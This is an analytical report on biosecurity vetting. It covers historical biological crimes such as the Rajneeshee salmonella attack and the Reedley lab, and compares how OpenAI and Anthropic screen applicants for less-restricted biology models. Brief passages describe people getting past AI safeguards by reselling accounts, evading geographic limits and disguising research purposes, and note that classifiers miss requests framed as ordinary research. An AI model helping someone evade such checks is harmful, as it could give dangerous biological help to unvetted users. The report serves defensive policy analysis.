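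Two cases account for about 93% of the victims. The Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, made an estimated 751 people ill. Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese physician and bacteriologist, infected an estimated 66 with typhoid and dysentery before police arrested him in 1966. His victims included patients and other health workers, and he seems to have wanted revenge for how the hospital had treated him as a trainee. Suzuki was an insider, and the Rajneeshees had a licensed laboratory, so the collection is clearly not a record of what unvetted people do. It also doesn't show that people with credentials are more dangerous, because the Rajneeshees' single attack on restaurants accounts for most of the victims.

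Carus could establish the perpetrators' training in only 59 of the 180 cases. In 23 of those 59 (39%), at least one perpetrator had a scientific or medical background, and 16 of the 23 involved a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. The true share of cases involving trained people is probably lower, because 91 of the cases with unknown perpetrators were anthrax threats, which take no skill. If untrained people made all 91 threats, the share falls to about 15%.

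Training mattered much more among perpetrators who went beyond threats. Untrained people obtained an agent in only six of their 36 cases, and Carus knew of just one in which they used it, when an Australian prisoner infected a guard with HIV. The prisoner's case is a minor exception to Carus's statement that everyone who made a victim ill had at least basic scientific or medical training.

Trained people are heavily over-represented among successful attackers, given how small a minority they are in any population. This is probably because training helps people carry out an attack, not because it makes them want to. It is still uncomfortable for an AI company, because the degree and laboratory job that make an applicant look legitimate are also what most of the untrained perpetrators lacked.

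The collection has obvious gaps. About 82% of the cases happened in North America, which probably reflects where Carus's sources were as well as where people committed the crimes. Several murderers chose a biological agent because they hoped the death would look natural, and any who succeeded in this would be missing from the collection. Skilled murderers are presumably better at disguising a murder, so the figures may understate their share. Carus (2015) also warned of overcounting in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, because some supposed attacks in the literature never happened or have little evidence behind them.

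Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) found a similar pattern of terrorism in a later dataset, the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland built from public sources. They counted 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people and injured 806. The period includes the anthrax letters, but the Rajneeshees still account for most of the injuries.

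### The Rajneeshees

The Rajneeshees had a large commune in Wasco County, Oregon, and wanted to win control of the county government. In September 1984 members contaminated restaurant food in the town of The Dalles with *Salmonella*, planning to keep residents at home on election day. Of the 751 people who fell ill, about 45 went to hospital and none died.

The commune had its own medical organisation with a licensed laboratory. A nurse, Ma Anand Puja, led the work on biological agents and relied on a trained laboratory technician. Clinical laboratories have ordinary reasons to keep *Salmonella*, and because it is not a select agent, the current US rules on dangerous pathogens would not apply.

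Oversight did little to limit the harm. The group had chosen an organism that rarely kills healthy adults because it wanted to incapacitate voters, and it gave up on the election without repeating the attack on a larger scale. Health officials who investigated the outbreak blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The truth came out a year later, after the group had split and its leader publicly accused his former aides. Investigators then searched the commune's laboratory and found a matching strain. Puja and another leader went to prison.

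The Rajneeshees would have passed a check of their laboratory's licence and their nurse's qualifications. A reviewer who read the local newspapers would have learned of the commune's bitter dispute with its neighbours over land and elections. That might have prompted questions, but it is a weak reason to refuse a clinic. The attack is therefore evidence against the claim that institutions rarely misuse what they hold, even though people usually remember it as the work of a cult.

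### Larry Wayne Harris and the first transfer rules

Larry Wayne Harris worked for a laboratory in Ohio and had links to white supremacist groups. In 1995 he ordered plague bacteria from a repository that supplies microbes to scientists. He claimed to represent a laboratory that did not exist and supported the claim with his employer's credentials. The repository sent the bacteria, but when Harris called to complain about the delivery, the staff began to doubt that he was a competent scientist. They alerted the CDC, and police recovered the vials unopened.

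Possessing plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud for misrepresenting himself. He pleaded guilty to one count and received probation. He said he wanted the bacteria for research into treatments. Investigators found no evidence of a worse purpose, according to Carus, but it is not known whether the arrest prevented an attack.

The case still alarmed Congress because a man with no laboratory of his own had obtained the pathogen that causes one of history's most feared diseases, and the supplier had broken no rule by sending it. Congress was already working on new terrorism laws after the Oklahoma City bombing that April. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Under the resulting CDC rules, which took effect in April 1997, laboratories had to register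 before sending or receiving a listed agent. The sender had to confirm that the recipient was registered, and both had to document the transfer.

These rules covered transfers but not possession. A laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped or received any did not have to register, and nobody checked the individual scientists. Congress added the FBI records check and controls on possession only after the anthrax letters.

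Harris is the best example of someone whom vetting would have stopped. His laboratory would not have been on a register, and a telephone call to his employer would probably have exposed him. He would have failed a simple check of whether an institution exists and knows the person using its name, which requires no judgement about his politics or state of mind. An AI company can easily run the same check. It addresses leakage as well as misuse, because Harris used a real laboratory's credentials for an order it had not approved. The government has not always made this check itself, as GAO showed when its investigators acquired laboratory equipment in the name of an invented non-profit.

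### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, killed at least 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It had also spent several years trying to carry out biological attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but no one is known to have fallen ill from these attempts. The group had considerable money and skilled scientists, some trained in microbiology.

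The group's biological weapons programme doesn't seem to have failed because of controls on pathogens. Carus thought too little was known to say why it failed, but cited reports that the group had used a relatively harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Genetic tests on samples from one of the group's buildings later supported those reports. The group also made basic technical mistakes, and police broke it up only after it had turned to chemical weapons.

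Aum had been a legally recognised religious corporation since 1989, ran companies and a hospital, and recruited graduates of good universities. Its legal status made the police cautious about investigating it. A supplier dealing with the hospital, or with a company not obviously linked to the group, could easily have taken it for a normal customer. If the group had applied in its own name, a reviewer would have found public accusations that it was involved in the disappearance of a lawyer who had opposed it. But Carus points out that American intelligence agencies missed Aum altogether, although it was openly hostile to the United States.

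Vetting would not have changed the result of Aum's biological programme, which failed anyway, but it might matter in a similar case today. Aum had staff, money and a clear wish to kill large numbers of people, and apparently lacked the practical knowledge to do it. Of these four cases, it gives the strongest reason to keep expert help away from dangerous groups, but much less reason to think that vetting institutions would identify such a group.

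### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a building-code officer in the small town of Reedley, California, saw a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside were thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of pathogens, and about 1,000 laboratory mice in filthy conditions. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, examines the case.

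Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada after a $330 million judgment against him for stealing American technology, ran the laboratory. He was living in the United States as "David He" and selling COVID tests. The laboratory was unlicensed, and his company could not produce a permit for any of its work there.

The contents of the vials are still partly unknown. When CDC inspectors visited in May 2023, they listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but they took the names from the labels and tested nothing. Many vials had no label or were marked in a code that nobody could fully read. CDC found no evidence of select agents. Local officials later reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", but they had no photograph of the label and had destroyed the contents by the time CDC replied to their email. The committee called CDC's response unacceptable.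 CDC told Newsweek that the committee's report contained numerous inaccuracies, and that the agency had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own.

The site was probably not a weapons laboratory. The committee thought the labelled pathogens, apart from the supposed Ebola, did not fit a weapons programme. According to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, three federal agencies concluded that the pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make test kits and "did not pose any risk to humans". The explanation is plausible, but the claim of no risk is too strong because nobody had tested the vials. The workers included former supermarket staff and mobile phone salespeople. One who looked after the mice said that he and his children had fallen ill around then, though officials did not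 establish why.

Of these examples, Zhu comes closest to an uncredentialed actor, but his company bought its pathogens from accredited American laboratories. The committee described the company as "little more than a corporate filing and a website". Federal rules required sellers to check a customer only if the order was for a select agent. A publicly funded jobs agency in Fresno County also helped the company find workers. A company that wants access to an AI model could show the same outward signs of being a real business.

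Moderately careful vetting would probably have excluded him. Either asking for a laboratory licence or visiting the site would have been enough. A criminal records check might have failed, because he was using a false name.

People responsible for biosafety also played little part in the discovery. In mid-2022, a customer suing over faulty tests obtained a court-ordered inspection of the company's earlier premises in Fresno, which revealed pathogens and toxins stored in juice and soda containers. The company then moved to Reedley. Prosecutors say Zhu was trying to escape the lawsuit, while the committee attributes the move to a fire and a threat of eviction. After Harper reported the warehouse, the FBI closed its inquiry within about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction there.

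Respectable institutions have also kept unrecorded pathogens, including the smallpox at NIH. They can be as careless about storage as unregulated laboratories and still respond very differently once the pathogens are discovered. NIH reported its smallpox at once and investigators could interview the staff, whereas Zhu lied to federal investigators about who he was.

### The house in Las Vegas and the prosecution

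Material linked to the Reedley business turned up again in January 2026, when police and the FBI searched two homes in Las Vegas. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center (SNCTC), says that somebody moved items from California for a planned laboratory and that the items reached one of the houses in late 2023. By then, officials in Reedley had destroyed the pathogens they found there. Zhu owned the Las Vegas house, but his lawyer told Newsday that Zhu had nothing to do with any laboratory in a Las Vegas home and had been in federal custody for three years.

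The garage seems to have been used more for storage than as a working laboratory. In KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*, the FBI said that most of the items were consistent with parts for medical test kits. It also found older, non-engineered influenza samples and saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public. These findings are only partly reassuring, because SNCTC says that investigators had tested just 15 of the 1,266 samples they recovered, or about 1%. They planned to test more.

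Some samples carried personal information linked to medical facilities in the area. The FBI did not say how the samples had reached the garage, but suspected fraud or another crime. If they came from those facilities, licensed institutions had let patients' samples pass to somebody with no right to hold them, which vetting the institutions is supposed to prevent.

Nevada charged the property manager, Ori Solomon, with improper disposal of hazardous waste. The waste was hydrochloric acid, not a pathogen, according to KTNV's *Police source describes falling deathly ill after entering garage*. Federal prosecutors had charged him separately over guns found in his home, but in May they asked the court to dismiss that case, NBC News Las Vegas' *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026) reported. The state charge was still pending then, according to KTNV's *Federal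 charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*.

In May 2026, a jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts. He had sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million, falsely claiming that they were American-made and had federal approval, and had lied to the Food and Drug Administration. None of the counts concerned the pathogens, which surprised Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba (ABC30, *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026). A similar gap in federal law had led prosecutors to rely on fraud charges against Harris 31 years earlier. The law now controls who may hold plague, but it still has no comparable rule for most of the organisms named on the Reedley labels.

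The court has postponed Zhu's sentencing twice. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gave the new date as 14 December, with a hearing on his request for a new trial set for 16 November. On 9 November, nearly four years after Harper noticed the hose, state officials went to the warehouse to remove the remaining test kits for destruction, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026). SNCTC's lessons from Las Vegas include the lack of clear authority to regulate or investigate such places.

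### Community laboratories

Zhu's warehouse is not typical of how amateurs work. Community laboratories are shared spaces where members of the public can take classes and run their own experiments, usually after safety training. One of the first, Genspace, opened in Brooklyn in 2010. Typical projects include identifying fish from their DNA and making harmless bacteria change colour. These laboratories generally work at BSL-1, the level of a teaching laboratory, and many ban pathogens altogether.

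Few people who do biology as a hobby or outside traditional institutions fit the stereotype of a loner in a garage. Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) surveyed 359 of them, and only about 8% worked exclusively at home. The true share may be higher, because people who answer such surveys are probably more sociable than those who don't.

No outbreak or biological attack is publicly known to have come from a community laboratory. The known problems among hobbyists have been smaller. In 2017 German authorities found disease-causing bacteria in gene-editing kits that an American company sold to amateurs. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control judged the risk of infection to be low, and the customers had not caused the contamination. A few self-described biohackers have injected themselves with untested treatments, which mainly endangers the user.

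This is a good record, but nobody knows how many hours of work it covers. Community laboratories without federal funding have no general duty to report accidents, and a mild infection might never reach a doctor. More importantly, members hardly ever handle dangerous organisms, so their record supports letting amateurs do low-risk biology but gives almost no information about how they would manage at BSL-3.

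Amateurs have sometimes attracted far more suspicion than they deserved. In 2004 Steven Kurtz, an artist who used biology in his exhibitions, called for help after his wife died in her sleep, and police found laboratory equipment in his home in Buffalo, New York. The FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were generally harmless species that a university geneticist had ordered for him, and prosecutors charged both men with fraud over the purchase. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in 2008. The only leak in the case came from the credentialed geneticist, who had broken his supplier's rules by passing the bacteria on.

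The FBI has since built relationships with community laboratories, and some of their organisers know whom to call if a member worries them. Members also work in view of one another. This gives them supervision that a person working at home lacks, and it doesn't require a university affiliation. An AI company could reasonably ask a community laboratory about its safety rules, who enforces them and which organisms it allows, and give it limited access based on the answers. Refusing help with virology would have little effect on most of these laboratories, since they don't work with dangerous viruses. Refusing help with molecular design would hinder them more, because designing and modifying harmless organisms is much of what their members come to do.

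## How AI companies decide who gets access

A community laboratory that applied for access to a less restricted biology model would face questions written for much larger organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly ask whether an applicant is a real organisation, has a good reason to do biology and controls its own accounts. They ask much less about how safely it runs its laboratories, and OpenAI largely lets the organisation decide which of its staff to trust.

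### OpenAI's programmes

GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, was in limited preview until September 2026. OpenAI says early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of those scores at predicting what a sequence does and near the 84th at designing new sequences. Counting only the best attempt overstates the model's typical performance, although customers can also run it ten times.

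In July 2026, before the worldwide release, applicants to the preview had to meet three conditions, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Their research had to be legitimate and have a clear public benefit. They needed a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. They had to limit access to staff with an approved need for it and protect their accounts from intruders. The person who submitted the application also had to pass a government ID check.

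Organisations that want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models apply separately through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which is both an application form and a contract. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. Permitted uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching, but each customer may do only the work described in its approved application. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access whenever it thinks this is necessary, without giving a refund.

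Much of this depends on the applicant's word. The contract requires the customer to promise that it has channels for reporting misconduct, reviews who has access, and has assigned someone to watch for insider threats. OpenAI can ask for documents, but a dishonest applicant can make these promises as easily as an honest one. A false statement breaches the contract, which should deter an established company with a reputation to protect more than a front set up to get access.

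OpenAI also runs, or ran until recently, a programme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety controls among the factors the company considers, although its newer application forms do not list them. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

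In May 2026 OpenAI added a programme for people who build defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI sponsors access for vetted developers anywhere in the world. One of the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also gave access to some US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. Applicants for sponsored access describe their plans, including biosecurity and access controls, in text boxes of up to 2,500 characters each (OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*). Trusted access for defenders is the first of five pillars in OpenAI's wider plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*.

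Biodefence organisations have an obvious claim to the best tools, but their mission is poor evidence that individual employees are trustworthy. The anthrax in the 2001 letters probably came from a biodefence laboratory. Some defensive work also requires the same knowledge an attacker would want. For example, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT‑Rosalind partly to study emerging biological threats.

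### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic said it manually vetted users exempted from its safeguards, checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. It has published less about its criteria than OpenAI has. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, noted in early September that the programme was still by invitation only and that Anthropic had described the vetting only in general terms. By November, life scientists could apply.

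OpenAI's programmes are for organisations, whereas Anthropic says it also gives Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals. An independent researcher may therefore be able to get access, though it is unclear what someone without an institution would have to show.

Anthropic loosens its safeguards for vetted users but doesn't remove them. According to IntuitionLabs, classifiers still screen Mythos 5.1 users for the same categories of harm, with a different threshold. This screening limits what an insider can get by openly asking for something dangerous. It is less effective against an insider who presents the work as ordinary research, which is more convincing from someone at a real research institute.

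Anthropic normally stores Mythos users' data for 30 days, but some customers do not want another company to hold their unpublished research. Under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic plans to let customers keep their questions and answers on their own computers, where automated monitoring will still examine them. Whether these records will be as reliable as evidence as the ones Anthropic stores now depends on whether a customer could alter or delete them before an investigator saw them.

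*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not the critical level above it, and that Google deployed precautionary safeguards. The table below leaves out Google DeepMind because it is unclear whether Google offers vetted biologists a less restricted version of Gemini.

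### What each programme checks

"Not stated" in the table means the company's descriptions of the programme do not mention a check, though the company may still carry it out. The Anthropic column combines the company's 2025 account of manual vetting with its 2026 descriptions of Mythos.

| Check | GPT‑Rosalind (preview terms) | OpenAI's general models | Rosalind Biodefense | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
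| Purpose | Legitimate research with public benefit | Approved research that fits the institution's mission | Defensive project with public benefit | Legitimacy of the organisation |
| Governance | Misconduct reporting, insider controls, named safety lead | Misconduct reporting, insider controls, named lead for insider threats | Applicant describes the team's readiness | Compliance with Anthropic's policies |
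| Biosafety | Not stated | Not stated | Biosecurity section, biosafety not stated | Not stated |
| Account security | Minimum necessary access, protection against intruders | Access reviews, 24-hour notice of compromise | Applicant describes its controls | Information security practices |
| Individual users | ID check on the applicant, customer approves the rest | Applicant's identity and authority, staff background checks "where appropriate" | Applicant lists who is involved, ID check not stated | Individuals can qualify, checks not stated |
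| Logging | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 30 days by default for Mythos |
| Withdrawal of access | Customer must remove users promptly, OpenAI's powers not stated | OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion | Not stated | Terms not stated |

The access programmes' published conditions address biosafety less than any other area in the table. Accidents make up most of the harm recorded at credentialed institutions, but these programmes are designed mainly to prevent misuse and leakage. A university with a poor safety record could meet most of the conditions.

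### Compared with the vetting of pathogen laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program relies much less on the applicant's word, because it requires an FBI check for each person and sends inspectors to the site. OpenAI verifies the person who applies and lets the customer choose the other users, so one ID check could cover several hundred scientists. None of the companies' published criteria include a laboratory visit.

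The lack of an FBI check may matter less than it seems, because nearly everyone passes that check. The lack of visits matters more for catching fake organisations such as the one in Reedley. A visit would be less useful for detecting a state programme hidden inside a working institute, and pointless for a customer that does all its biology on computers.

Like the Program, OpenAI approves customers only for particular work. But "biomedical research" covers almost anything a university biologist might ask, so a customer could move far from its original project without obviously breaking the terms.

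AI companies have one large advantage over the Program because they can watch the work itself. Inspectors see a laboratory for a few days a year at most and otherwise depend on what it reports. Texas A&M stayed silent about an infection for a long time, so a promise to report misuse within 24 hours can't be worth much alone. But if OpenAI reviews what its customers ask, it could find misuse before anyone reports it.

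OpenAI's contract also gives customers a financial reason to be careful. If anyone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. A large company's lawyers would probably insist on decent account controls before the company signed.

### Shared, stolen and resold accounts

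Model access can leak even if nobody shares or steals a password. A scientist can ask the model a friend's question and forward the answer, which leaves no unusual login to detect. An employee could also use a company's account for unapproved work, much as Larry Wayne Harris used his employer's credentials.

A market for unauthorised access already exists. For example, the grant application on smallpox-like viruses that Anthropic's classifier let pass came from a reseller's customer. Resale defeats vetting because the company approves one customer and someone else asks the questions. Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that the researchers whom Anthropic cut off had got around its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Disguising the purpose is more worrying, since many people hide their location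 only because a service isn't available where they live.

These cases involved ordinary accounts, so they do not show that anyone has sold access from inside a vetted programme. But a vetted account can do more, so it would presumably sell for more. Anthropic has paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials, among other threats. Screening customers is also hard in related industries. In tests, some companies that sell synthetic DNA filled orders they should have stopped.

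*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes ways to protect databases of sensitive pathogen data, and many of these methods would also work for AI model accounts. If an account requires a physical security key, a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Software can flag a login from an unexpected country, or a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves a job. It can do this without reading the content, which should make it easier for companies with trade secrets to accept. The paper warns that nobody yet has good records of normal behaviour to compare against, so false alarms are likely.

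Cutting off a stolen account quickly is valuable, but the thief keeps whatever answers the model has already given. The size of the leak is roughly:

answers leaked = questions per day × days until someone notices

Daily limits and alerts both reduce how many answers a thief can get from a stolen account. A thief who asks 300 questions a day for ten days before anyone notices gets 3,000 answers. If the company limits each account to 100 questions a day and an alert reveals the theft after two days, the thief gets 200, though 200 good answers might be enough for someone who knows exactly what to ask. Limits also annoy paying scientists, particularly those who run automated analyses that send thousands of requests.

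Account sharing between colleagues is harder to spot because the borrower is likely to work in the same building, keep the same hours and ask about similar topics. Security keys would make casual sharing inconvenient. But people share logins partly because getting their own takes weeks, so the best safeguard may be to make it easy to add a new user properly.

### Biosafety certificates and an incident registry

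GovAI wants developers to require biosafety certification, which would fill the gap in the biosafety row. The requirement is aimed partly at well-meaning newcomers without safety training, who would pass a check on intentions.

Such a requirement could do some good even if the certificate predicted accidents poorly, because laboratories would have to train staff and write procedures to get one. But a certificate is only as reliable as the inspection behind it, and Dugway was registered when it shipped live anthrax. A certifier that watched people work and asked to see reports of past accidents would learn more than one that read the safety manual. An applicant with no reports to show might deserve extra questions, since even careful laboratories have accidents.

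The certificate would also have to fit the work. A team that only analyses genetic data on computers has no laboratory to inspect, and a group that works with harmless yeast doesn't need the procedures of a BSL-3 laboratory. Requiring the same certificate from all of them would add cost without improving safety much.

GovAI's second priority is a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology. It would build on existing systems, such as the Federal Select Agent Program's reports, but take reports from more organisations and cover work done with AI. Laboratories would need shared definitions so that they all count the same kinds of events as incidents.

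A registry would have the usual weaknesses of self-reporting. But it could help measure how much work each group does, which comparisons of laboratory accidents have lacked. AI companies know how many vetted users they have and how much they ask. If laboratories reported accidents on work that a model had helped with, and companies shared the number of users, researchers could calculate accidents per person-year for different kinds of institution. They could not tell from this alone whether the model's advice had caused an accident, and companies might be reluctant to share figures that rivals could use.

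GovAI also wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to consider biosafety standards when they decide whom to back. This could reach private companies that federal funding rules don't cover. Its remaining priority is self-driving laboratories, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out. GovAI proposes containment standards for these laboratories and conditions under which an experiment must stop until someone has reviewed it. A robot working overnight could repeat a mistake many times before anyone arrived.

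### Specialised biology tools

The problem extends beyond general chatbots to models trained on biological data, which scientists use to predict the effects of a mutation or propose a new protein. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out an approach to managing access to these models for NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. Academic groups often publish such tools openly, after which no company can check users or cut them off.

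Another way to limit dangerous capabilities is to control the data that models learn from. Developers left certain viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both then did worse on tasks involving viruses. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, its performance on those viruses improved. Leaving out data is therefore a safeguard for an openly published model only while the data stay hard to get.

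Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five levels. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions, while the highest would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. For the most sensitive data, they favour trusted research environments, which some health researchers already use for patient records. Approved scientists send their software to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that have passed a check, so a departing employee would have no copy of the data to take to the next job.

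The scheme would apply only to new data, so it could not withdraw data that is already public. The team describes its levels as hypotheses that need testing. Some models can use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do, without the experimental results that the scheme restricts most tightly. If this works well in general, regulators would have to restrict far more data to get the same protection, and many more scientists would need approval.

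*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND, a research organisation, proposed nine measures in August 2026, including protecting biological tools and data. The proposal's lead author, Steph Guerra, was more concerned about open data from universities than about drug companies' data, which are mostly secret already. She wanted legitimate scientists to keep using the sensitive material through tiered access. Owens notes that limiting what is public could slow science.

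### Small laboratories and poorer countries

OpenAI's conditions are much easier for a large institution to meet than for a small one. Its contract gives separation of duties among staff with special access as an example of an insider control, but a laboratory of four people can hardly divide duties this way. A small firm also can't easily promise to cover claims that might follow from a stolen password. A drug company has compliance staff who can handle all this quickly. The conditions have a security purpose, but they also favor large institutions, and there is little evidence that these have fewer accidents or insider threats than small ones for the same amount of work.

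Access also depends on location. GPT‑Rosalind was limited to American business customers for its first five months, apart from the biodefence programme. Even approved customers can lose access for political reasons. Anthropic's Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and the company restored it to a group of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval. A laboratory in Kenya or Bangladesh that built its research around such a model would be taking a considerable risk.

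Companies have tried to lower some of these barriers. Rosalind Biodefense is free, accepts applications from around the world and welcomes small and medium-sized companies. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists worldwide. A subscription makes Claude cheaper but doesn't give a virologist permission to use its strongest biology capabilities.

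Outbreaks make the problem more urgent. OpenAI has given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and was dealing with an Ebola outbreak at the time. Local scientists who handled the first patients' samples might have to work through a foreign organisation to get the same help. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing can save lives. AI companies could also speed up access during outbreaks by approving public health laboratories in advance. Dropping checks during an outbreak would be riskier, because a malicious applicant could use the emergency as a cover story.

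The unfairness depends heavily on how much biology the companies restrict. Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, wrote 542 test questions to help developers restrict less. They think a model should refuse to answer 249 for almost everybody, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the other 144 for anyone. These proportions reflect the test's purpose, and the team considers only a tiny fraction of biology as a whole dangerous enough to restrict. Anthropic's general model still blocks molecular design, which many scientists need for harmless work. If the company could narrow that restriction safely, far fewer people would have to apply for access.

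Closer supervision could replace some of the institutional requirements for those who do apply. A small laboratory might accept security keys, a daily limit and longer storage of its questions in return for access, and a company could relax these terms after a year without problems. This would cost the company more per customer because someone has to review the alerts. A fair process would also tell applicants why they were rejected. Scientists can appeal if the Federal Select Agent Program refuses them. OpenAI, however, tells applicants to Rosalind Biodefense that it cannot give detailed feedback on rejected proposals, though they may submit a revised one.

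An honest laboratory that an AI company turns away may still use AI. Marshall and colleagues found that some models freely provide high-risk information that others refuse to give. A scientist who gives up on an application can switch to one of those models, and if the model runs on the laboratory's own computers, no company will see what the scientist asks.

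## Comparing the risk from institutions and individuals

Vetting turns away some honest scientists to keep out a much smaller number of dangerous people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each group would do with the same access. The records of pathogen laboratories, attackers and amateurs measure different things, so comparing them requires some calculation, with assumed numbers where data are missing.

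### A formula for expected harm

The harm to expect from a group of users in a year is:

expected harm = number of users × chance of intent or error × chance of success given access × severity

The second term is the chance that a user tries to cause harm or makes a dangerous mistake that year. For an accident, "success" means that the mistake gets past the safeguards and hurts somebody. Severity is the amount of harm that results, measured in deaths or illnesses, for example. Leakage increases the first term because a shared or stolen account adds an unapproved user.

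No single record covers all four terms.

| Record | Terms it informs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program reports | Number of users, chance of error | Intent that nobody noticed |
| Insider attacks | Intent and success combined, for people with access | Either term separately |
| Carus's collection of biological crimes | Success, with and without training | People who wanted to attack and gave up |
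| Lists of laboratory escapes | Severity of accidents | How much work went on without an escape |
| Trials of AI help | Success | Intent and severity |

The formula also assumes that each user decides independently, which is not true of state weapons programmes. If a government decides to make a weapon, several hundred approved scientists may start working on it at once, regardless of how likely each was to have bad intent.

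### Insiders and outsiders on the same scale

About 9,000 people have approved access to select agents. If the number was similar from 2001 to 2024, that is about 216,000 person-years of access (9,000 × 24). Assuming that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, people with access carried out one mass attack in that period, or about one per 216,000 person-years.

The obvious case of an attack by outsiders is the Rajneeshees' poisoning of restaurant food in Oregon. The United States had a little over 200 million adults on average between 1980 and 2024, or roughly 10 billion person-years in total, so one case gives a rate of 1 per 10 billion person-years. On these figures, the insider rate is about 46,000 times as high.

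A rate based on one event is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 events. The insider rate could therefore be as low as 1 in 8.5 million or as high as 1 in 39,000, and the outsider rate could be as high as 1 in 1.8 billion. Even the lowest insider rate is about 200 times the highest outsider rate, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

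The choice of cases and dates matters more. Starting the count in 2001, the year of the anthrax letters, raises the insider rate, while a count starting in 2002 would include no insider attacks. Nobody knows how many people had access in 2001. The Rajneeshees had a nurse and a licensed laboratory, so a stricter definition of an outsider would leave no mass poisonings by outsiders.

Even if the gap is real, insiders' access to the means of attack could explain it, so it doesn't show that insiders are worse people. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 in each group wants to carry out such an attack in a given year. To match the two rates, would-be attackers with access would have to succeed about 46% of the time, and those without it 1 time in 100,000. That difference is believable if the insider already has anthrax spores and the outsider has only a motive. Outsiders could even be ten times as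 likely as insiders to want an attack, provided that only one in a million of their attempts succeeded. We therefore can't tell from the two rates whether vetting selects much safer people or makes no difference.

A company deciding who gets an AI model needs to compare vetted and unvetted people who have the same access. The record for dangerous pathogens includes almost no unvetted people with access. The closest comparison is with the years before 2003, when scientists worked with these pathogens without an FBI check, though their employers had hired and supervised them. From 2003 to 2024, people with approved access worked about 198,000 person-years, and none is known to have carried out a mass attack. But if the rate were still one attack per 216,000 person-years, there would be a 40% chance of seeing no attack in that time, so the record can't show whether the check helped.

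Accidents are far more common than attacks. In 2024, about 8 in every 1,000 people with access received health services after a possible exposure, nearly 1,700 times the rate of insider attacks. None of those people fell ill, however, while the 2001 anthrax letters killed five.

### What zero reported thefts can prove

Registered laboratories reported no thefts from 2015 to 2024. With about 9,000 people over ten years, that is roughly 90,000 person-years. If thefts happen independently at a rate r per person-year, the chance of seeing none in T person-years is:

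e^(−rT)

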